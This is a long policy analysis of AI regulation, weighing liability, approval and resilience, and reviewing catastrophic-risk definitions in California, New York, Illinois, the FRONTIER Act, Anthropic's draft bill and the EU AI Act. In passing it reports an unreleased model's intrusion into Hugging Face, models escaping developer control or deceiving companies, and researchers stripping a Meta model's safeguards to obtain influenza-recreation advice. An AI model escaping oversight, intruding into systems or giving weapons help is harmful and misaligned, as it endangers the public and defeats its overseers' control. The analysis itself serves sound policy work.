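| Who knows the risk better? | Mostly the manufacturer | The manufacturer, though a regulator can demand trials and compare them | The developer knows the model, and governments know more about possible attackers |
| Can the company pay? | Usually | Usually, but perhaps not if a popular drug harms many patients | For one death, yes; for a $1 trillion catastrophe, no |
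| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Seldom, because a crash is obvious and experts can examine the car | More easily, because a side effect can look like ordinary illness | Easily, if the harm is slow or has many causes |
| What does prior regulation cost? | Little, if officials only test samples | A lot, including years of trials | Little per country while few developers build such models |

Liability suits cars best. The case for checking drugs beforehand is stronger, because patients may never connect an illness with a medicine they took years ago. For frontier models, liability can work when a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, but not when the damage is more than the developer could pay for.

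Developers know the most about frontier models, so the knowledge test would normally favour liability. But a company may not act on what it knows, and OpenAI missed several warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face. This is a good reason to require developers to report what they find, even if officials could not have designed a better test of the models.

Regulation may also become more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models using more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A law that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will therefore apply to more and more developers, perhaps one day including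 private individuals. Limiting the law to the most advanced models of the time would keep it narrow, but it would stop covering older models that are still dangerous.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using only one. A regulator who knows little about individual companies can set a minimum safety standard that suits most of them. A company with an unusually dangerous product still has a reason to exceed that standard, because its victims can sue.

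### What prompted the rules for drugs and cars

Historically, the regulation of drugs and cars in the United States has not followed a neat division in which governments deal with individual harm after it occurs and society-wide harm beforehand.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the mixture. Federal officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress made companies give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though a company could go ahead if the agency did not object in time.

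Congress tightened drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application because she wanted more evidence of safety. Since 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and has had to show that the drug works.

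Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* describes the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive in the United States that research had shown might cause cancer. Cancer harms individuals, yet the clause was one of the strictest rules in American law to apply before harm occurred.

Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars in 1966, when road crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, but it did not require approval before sale. An American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet the standards, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards, investigates defects and can order a recall. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. Governments have therefore regulated the same harm to individuals both with and without approval before sale.

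How easily a company can correct a mistake explains why American drugs need approval and American cars don't better than the number of victims does, since cars were killing far more people. A manufacturer can recall a car with bad brakes and repair it, but no company can remove a drug from a patient who has swallowed it. The same reasoning supports testing an AI model before release even if it doesn't threaten civilisation, as long as some people would suffer harm that the company could not undo. This might happen if a developer published a model for anyone to download and then found a dangerous fault.

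The main American laws on drugs and cars also followed large numbers of deaths, which is the pattern Musk complained about. The deaths were terrible for the victims, but the country survived to pass the laws. With thalidomide, Americans learned mostly from a disaster in other countries. After a worldwide disaster, there would be no unharmed country to learn from it, so governments have to act before one happens, on weaker evidence, and will sometimes restrict things that were safe.

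### A decision with an unknown probability

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a new kind of AI model, which will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for everything people would gain or lose. The last three columns show the average result if the chance that the model is dangerous is 1%, 5% or 20%.

| Policy | Safe | Dangerous | 1% | 5% | 20% |
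|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −900 | 90 | 50 | −100 |
| Prepare society to withstand harm | 90 | −410 | 85 | 65 | −10 |
| Require testing and approval | 60 | −140 | 58 | 50 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government can be too strict or too lenient. If the model is safe, a ban costs people the full $100 billion they could have gained, approval costs them $40 billion, and unnecessary preparation costs $10 billion. If the model is dangerous, people lose $900 billion more without new rules than with a ban.

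These errors also differ in who notices them. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame. When it delays a useful one, few of the patients who die ever hear of the treatment that might have saved them. Officials may therefore be stricter than the figures justify. AI companies have the opposite bias, because they receive much of the gain from a release and bear only part of the loss.

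Cost-benefit analysis picks the policy with the highest average result. With these figures, a government should make no new rules if the chance of danger is below 2%, prepare society if it is between 2% and 10%, require approval between 10% and 30%, and ban the model above that. The method is sensible, but here the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of danger, which nobody can calculate. The AI experts' median of 3% and Christiano's 15% were for different events, but if they were used in this table, the first would lead to preparing society and the second to requiring approval.

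The precautionary principle, in its usual form, allows a government to take measures against a serious danger before scientists have proved that the danger is real. EU courts have added that health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. The principle gives a government a reason to reject "no new rules", but it does not determine which of the other policies to choose. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe leads to testing and approval, or amounts to a ban if no existing test can prove it.

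A stricter approach, maximin, compares only the worst result of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the table this is the ban, whose worst result is zero. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin recommend a maximin approach to AI in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They rely largely on Sunstein, who suggested turning the precautionary principle into an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They also point out that the benefits of future AI are uncertain, in reply to people who doubt the danger because it is uncertain.

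Arbel and colleagues would regulate AI as a technology, starting while companies are still developing it, which is what "systemic" means in their title. They describe an experiment that shows why they don't want to wait until somebody uses a model. Researchers spent roughly $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. They acknowledge that the advice is not the hardest part of making such a weapon, but a rule about safeguards is of little use if anyone with $200 can remove them.

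Arbel and colleagues don't want to ban AI research, but in the table, maximin by itself leads to a ban, and would even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Suppose testing caught every dangerous model, so that the only possible loss was the $1 billion cost of the tests. Someone who applied maximin strictly would still choose the ban, giving up a probable $60 billion to avoid losing $1 billion.

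A looser version works better and is closer to what they propose. The government rules out any policy that could end in catastrophe, then weighs the costs and benefits of those that remain. If it treats a loss above $300 billion as a catastrophe, only approval and the ban are left, and approval is better unless the chance of danger is above 30%. The government still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and roughly estimate the probability, but it no longer has to distinguish 1% from 5%.

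Some people object that so much caution would deprive humanity of enormous benefits. Arbel and colleagues reply that many of the benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and that people would go on inventing things without very powerful AI. They add that governments could relax the rules if an asteroid or a lethal pandemic threatened humanity. They acknowledge that this might leave too little time to develop the AI needed, but think a small gain in readiness is a poor reason to have no regulation.

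Their best reply is that if one generation is cautious, the next can still speed up, but nobody can reverse extinction. This argument is strong for a short delay and weaker for a long one, because people who die waiting for a cure cannot make the choice later, and a country that slows down alone may let another country take the risk.

### Preparing society to withstand harm

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the second row of the table. They made their case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson mostly accepted their view that AI will change the economy slowly, but thought AI's dangers justified government control over what companies may release.

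They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. None of these features rules a measure out, but each calls for a stronger justification. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and licences for new models as severe.

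Their main objection to controlling who has dangerous AI is that the control will not last. States could restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and to hide. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict those models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

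This would make the table's $140 billion loss under testing and approval too low. If unapproved models soon had the same abilities, the loss might be $700 billion. At a 20% chance of danger, approval would then average −$92 billion, much worse than the −$10 billion for preparing society.

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, rewards for people who report software flaws, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

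Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as a precedent. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Governments did not ban these programs, and defenders came to rely on them because defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

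Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic version of the same idea, which they call adaptation. They divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. If people use AI to make false election videos, for example, a country can do three things:

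1. Avoid the harmful use, by making election interference a crime or by checking that social media accounts belong to real people.
2. Defend against the initial harm, with public information campaigns and labels that show where a video came from.
3. Remedy the effects, by investigating what happened and, in an extreme case, holding the election again.

Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to limits on models. In Britain, speed limits and publicity campaigns similarly helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without a ban on cars. They also compare adaptation with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to preparation.

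The intrusion into Hugging Face, two months after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, supports both sides. Hugging Face's defences worked, but the attack came from an unreleased model inside a leading company, so a containment rule would have applied to one known developer and might have prevented the incident. October's PHP flaw also shows that a delay of a few months can help a lot if defenders use it to prepare a repair.

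The line between resilience and prior regulation is also less clear than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. A law that made every DNA supplier screen its orders would apply before any harm occurred and would burden companies that had harmed no one. It would be extraordinary by two of their three tests. It is probably still a good law, because screening costs little and covers a physical step that an attacker can't easily avoid. Those are ordinary cost-benefit reasons, and they could also justify some rules for AI developers.

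Resilience offers the least protection against harms that a society cannot recover from. A society can rerun an election or restore a hospital's records only if enough of its institutions survive. Some preparation is valuable even against the worst cases, since better ventilation and early detection might keep an epidemic from becoming that severe. But resilience cannot be the only protection if a single failure might make recovery impossible.

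Governments have been slow to invest in it even for smaller dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who would have to cooperate. Congress would have to provide money, and agencies would have to work with one another and with thousands of hospitals, schools and local authorities, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. RAND offers governments a more self-interested reason to make the effort. It describes managing large AI risks as one of five races between countries, because accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI.

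### What risk assessment can miss

Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has argued for regulating AI before harm occurs. Such regulation can change how a company designs a system, and nobody has to work out afterwards which of many people caused an injury. But she criticizes lawmakers in Europe and the United States for adopting one version, in which companies assess and reduce risks, without noticing what it leaves out.

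Regulation before harm occurs works best on harm that people can measure. An inspector can check how much of a toxic chemical is in a river, but there is no agreed test for whether an algorithm is fair or respects someone's dignity. Political choices can also be hard to see when they are expressed as numbers. When American regulators used animal experiments to set limits for chemicals in food, they applied a safety factor of 100 to allow for the difference between animals and people. That figure was a judgement about how much caution the public deserved, although it looked scientific.

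Companies and officials who assess risks also tend to assume that people will use the technology once its flaws are fixed. Kaminski discusses an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past treatment. Treating Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than treating white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The researchers who discovered this recommended predicting a better measure of need than cost. This reasonable change would help future patients, but not those who had already missed out on extra care.

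Rules that apply before harm occurs usually do not compensate the people they fail to protect, and sometimes they remove those people's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law. Blocking lawsuits also deprives regulators of information, because lawsuits reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. A legislature can avoid much of this by stating that approval does not protect a company from lawsuits. Shavell's combination of regulation and liability would also work best under such a rule.

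Safety engineers have a related difficulty. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) responds to growing demands that AI safety assessments cover discrimination, misinformation and damage to democracy. It calls these systemic harms, meaning broad effects on communities and institutions, which is close to Smuha's societal harm. The paper agrees that such harms matter but argues that a safety assessment cannot deal with them.

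Bow-tie analysis is a method for managing the risk of a specific unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. An engineer writes the event in the middle of a page, lists its causes on the left with the controls that might stop each one, and lists its consequences on the right with the measures that might limit them. This works because the event is definite and the company controls many of its causes. A decline in trust in elections has no such event to put in the middle. It develops over years, and politicians, newspapers and the economy all contribute to it, so nobody could find it by testing a model's answers.

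Fearnley and colleagues also worry that engineers won't know what to do if "harm" covers every bad outcome. They would add only psychological harm to the physical harm that engineers already assess. Doctors can often identify psychological harm, and there are cases to learn from. In one study, popular chatbots gave harmful material about eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts. Under the proposal, chatbot companies would test before release for much of what families now sue them over.

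Their limit is sensible for engineers, but it would worsen the problem Kaminski worries about if governments relied on safety assessments alone. No one would then be responsible for the harms that are hardest to measure.

Smuha answers this problem with three mechanisms from European environmental law:

- Impact assessment: before approving a project that may seriously affect the environment, an authority has to study the effects and let the public comment, including people whom the project would not harm.
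- Public monitoring: the European Environment Agency collects independent information, so that citizens don't have to discover pollution for themselves.
- Rights to take part: anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and challenge a decision that ignored these rights.

If these rules applied to AI, a welfare office that wanted to use an algorithm would first publish an assessment of its likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Citizens could point out what the office had missed. If the project went ahead, the office would keep records, check the system regularly for bias, and publish the results of independent audits. If the office skipped these steps, a citizen could go to court even if she had never claimed a benefit. Standing would therefore largely stop being an obstacle, but only in cases about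 breaches of the procedure.

Smuha concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking the rule of law down into observable parts, as existing international indexes do. For the welfare office, these might include how often officials overrule the algorithm and whether they can explain a refusal. Such measures would be incomplete, but they could show a trend early enough to respond. The greater danger is that an office completes the paperwork and changes nothing, because a duty to assess an effect doesn't require the office to prevent it.

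The environmental model works best for public bodies and for harm that builds slowly. It is harder to apply to a frontier AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because publishing everything the model can do could help an attacker. In such cases, an independent inspector with access to the confidential results would have to take over part of the public's role.

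## How American laws define catastrophic risk

The main US laws on frontier models apply before harm occurs, but they cover only single large disasters. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one. All of them use much the same definition of "catastrophic risk". This definition largely determines which dangers a developer must look for before releasing a model and which it can leave to other laws.

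### California's definition

California came first with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a danger has to meet five conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material. The law gives no probability for "material", so one company could draw the line at 1% and another at one in a million.
2. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, would materially contribute to the harm. The model doesn't have to be the only cause.
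3. The harm is large: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
4. The harm arises from a single incident. The law doesn't define "incident".
5. The model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

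The law excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. A developer can ignore information a model provides if anyone could find it in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion would cover a recipe copied from a textbook, but probably not advice on why a particular experiment failed. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model didn't contribute materially to it. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage to property, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash wouldn't meet the definition even if AI agents caused it.

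The definition specifies which disasters a developer should consider, but the developer decides how much risk to accept. Unlike Britain's criterion for industrial accidents, the definition sets no limit on how often a disaster may happen.

### What companies have to do

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework describes how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it adds and how it protects the model from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, on the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers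 have lighter duties, but no frontier developer may punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, such as a missing document, a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. The state cannot use the law to stop a release, and a disaster is not itself a violation. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore contribute to dozens of deaths without breaking this law.

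Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar event only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An analysis by a California Assembly committee shows that lawmakers deliberately limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This saves companies some paperwork, but the state may not hear about near misses, which are the best warning it could get.

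SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed in December 2025. The legislature had first voted for a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, but the governor then negotiated a text that closely follows California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

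Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It covers models and companies of the same size as California's law does, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, and also has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

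Audits partly answer ARI's objection, but an auditor needs something definite to check. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports a complaint from TechNet, an industry group, that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective" conclusions without national standards. The complaint would have more force if auditors had to decide whether a company's framework was good enough, but they only check whether the company follows it. The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

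The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were not theoretical and mentioned the "first AI-inspired mass shooting". Under California's wording, a shooting would not normally qualify, however many people died, because a gun is not one of the listed weapons and a person fires it. Lawmakers can easily win support for these laws with examples that the definition leaves out.

### The FRONTIER Act

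In Congress, the main proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted real federal oversight and Trahan accepted broad preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two then split the draft into smaller bills. They put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

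The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's definition, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds help with cyber weapons to the listed causes, so a cyberattack could qualify even if people directed it. A company must also report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt. An intrusion like the one into Hugging Face would probably have to be reported.

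The bill's duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, also registers with the government, publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
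- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hires a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

Because this bill counts spending, it covers well-funded companies that sell little. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years would count as large under this bill but not under SB 53. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let a smaller company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 calculations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

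### What the verifiers would judge

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, after finding that each was independent of the AI industry. A verifier would see the company's confidential material and report to the government at least every six months. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a verifier, because the bill makes verifiers immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Verifiers' main incentive to be careful would therefore be the threat of losing their licences.

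Under the bill, verifiers would apply a standard that SB 53 lacks. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $3 billion and a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. It would pass a simple comparison of averages, but a verifier who gave extra weight to very large harms could reject it. The bill doesn't specify which approach is right. It also doesn't specify how to measure the benefits, and a developer will usually be able to produce a high estimate of them.

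If a verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then says whether that is enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix shortcomings before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Who could stop a model

The bill's strongest power belongs to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has two stages:

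1. The secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to correct the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
2. If the danger continues, the secretary publishes a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

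A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" may limit the secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a material chance of disaster, so a secretary could argue that any such chance is "present" as soon as the model exists. A judge might read the phrase more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by specifying how soon the disaster must be expected.

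Anthropic has proposed much tighter limits on this power. Politico published the company's draft bill on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and lists the causes as biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

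Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A secretary with FRONTIER's powers could shut down a company for political reasons and face no ordinary court review for weeks. But a virus or a swarm of agents could spread during a hearing. A better compromise might let the secretary act at once but require a judge to review the order within days.

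The draft is weaker than FRONTIER in other ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Hashim cites the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's warning that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could defeat lawsuits like the one four non-profits brought in California in November. Hashim says the draft has better rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER.

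| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | One audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; a few duties start in January 2027 and most in January 2028 | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
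| Anthropic's draft | Discussion draft; Anthropic has promised changes | Evaluators who certify themselves |

### Sixty deaths and six hundred

Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. Suppose also that over two years, 600 people in different towns die after a chatbot encourages them to harm themselves or to stop taking their medicine. The table applies California's definition to both cases and to a gradual loss of public trust in elections.

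| Condition | Nerve agent | Chatbot conversations | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Yes | Yes, in total | No |
| Single incident | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Listed cause | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | No | No |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes | No | No |

In the railway case, the developer should have assessed the danger before releasing the model, and it has to report the attack afterwards. Under FRONTIER, the secretary of commerce could suspend the model if it still posed an imminent risk. But the attack would have fallen outside the definition if the terrorist had used ordinary explosives, because the model's advice would not have concerned a listed weapon. SB 53 would also not have applied if he had used a model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Even where SB 53 applies, the families would get no compensation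 under it and would have to sue under ordinary law, which it leaves in place.

The 600 chatbot deaths are ten times as many, but the special rules don't cover them. Even if a court treated one faulty update as a single incident behind all of them, the rules would not apply, because bad medical advice is not a weapon or a cyberattack, encouraging suicide is not normally murder, and the chatbot never escaped anyone's control. The families would rely on wrongful death claims like those already before the courts, and states could enforce consumer law. States also have specific rules for chatbots. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to keep a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue.

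Loss of trust in elections meets none of these laws' conditions for catastrophic risk. A state can punish someone who publishes a fake video of a candidate, but these laws don't require frontier developers to assess whether their models gradually make voters distrust everything they see. A citizen who sued over this loss of trust would probably lack standing in federal court. The laws also don't require developers to assess the risk of gradual disempowerment, even though some researchers consider it an existential risk.

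### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

FRONTIER would make this division more formal. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits for it, or incident reporting. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal law.

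Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, favours roughly this division. He wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This makes sense, because a nerve agent or computer worm can easily cross a border, and federal agencies know more about terrorists and foreign hackers than a state attorney general does.

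Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, adds that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His example is that one law may require a website to verify ages while another restricts the personal data it needs to do so. This problem is real, but it is a weak argument for overriding SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

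Critics object that the threshold excludes almost everyone AI harms. No known AI incident has reached it, so all the victims so far fall outside it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a harsher criticism, that the draft lets technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts".

A company that causes 40 deaths can still face lawsuits and prosecution, because the threshold only determines when additional duties or powers apply. The accusation therefore misreads the threshold, though it is a fairer criticism of the emergency powers. A model that contributed to five separate attacks, each killing 40 people, might never meet the definition.

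The exact death threshold matters less when a company assesses a model before release. Nobody can predict whether a nerve agent attack would kill 40 people or 400, so a developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent has to take the danger seriously either way. The list of causes and the single-incident requirement exclude far more than the 50-death threshold does. Lowering the threshold to ten would still exclude all 600 deaths in the chatbot case.

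Supporters of a narrow definition reply that it keeps the law enforceable. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of FRONTIER's sponsors as saying that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most advanced models. A verifier can test whether a model helps with nerve agents, but companies and officials might argue for years about how to measure its effect on trust in elections.

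A narrow law is also easier to pass. Even Republican senator Ted Cruz hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

This is a good reason to have a separate law for catastrophes, as long as other laws cover the remaining harm. FRONTIER's preemption clause might prevent them from doing so. Its wording on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't clearly limited to catastrophic ones. If a state required chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users, a company could argue that federal law blocked the requirement, even though the federal definition doesn't include those deaths. The exception for children would not help because the users are adults. Congress could solve this by limiting the clause to incidents that developers must report under the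 federal law.

The preemption would also have no end date. The Great American AI Act draft, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on how companies build models for three years, unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia criticised a three-year limit of this kind because three years is "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to a permanent rule, since states would have to wait for Congress whenever a new danger appeared.

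Anthropic's position on preemption has been less consistent. Amodei wrote in June that preemption should be "surgical" and that Congress should not override state law unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as his company's proposals. After the October criticism, Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November, her office published a summary of a new version of the bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The current bill will lapse in early January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities begins. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s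 worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not yet agreed on preemption, and President Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry.

A federal floor would let a state require developers to report the 600 chatbot deaths even if federal law didn't. But companies would lose the single national standard they want, and someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law was stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises that question, which could be hard to answer if, for example, a state set a shorter reporting deadline than federal law but covered fewer kinds of incident.

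## How European law defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more kinds of harm than the American laws on frontier models. One of its two main sets of rules covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and the safety functions of some products, and mainly protects the health, safety and rights of the people a system affects. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in this law means certain dangers from the most capable models.

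Only the rules on systemic risk are fully in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses. Duties for uses such as hiring will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The amendment also banned AI systems that are meant to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that can make them and lack reasonable safeguards. It did not change the definition of systemic risk.

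People who face a biased hiring tool will therefore wait longer for their new protections than society will for rules on frontier models. Lawmakers said they delayed the protections because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Critics might still see the delay as proof that remote dangers distract lawmakers from present harm.

### What the definition requires

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk. A risk has to meet three conditions:

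1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it.
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This can be because the models reach so many people, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm can be reasonably foreseeable and need not have happened yet.
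3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build on a model and their customers. A flaw that passes into thousands of apps would qualify.

The definition has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require a single incident, so a slow harm can qualify in principle. The difficulty is mostly with the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could mean any of three things:

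- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. Almost nothing would then count, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
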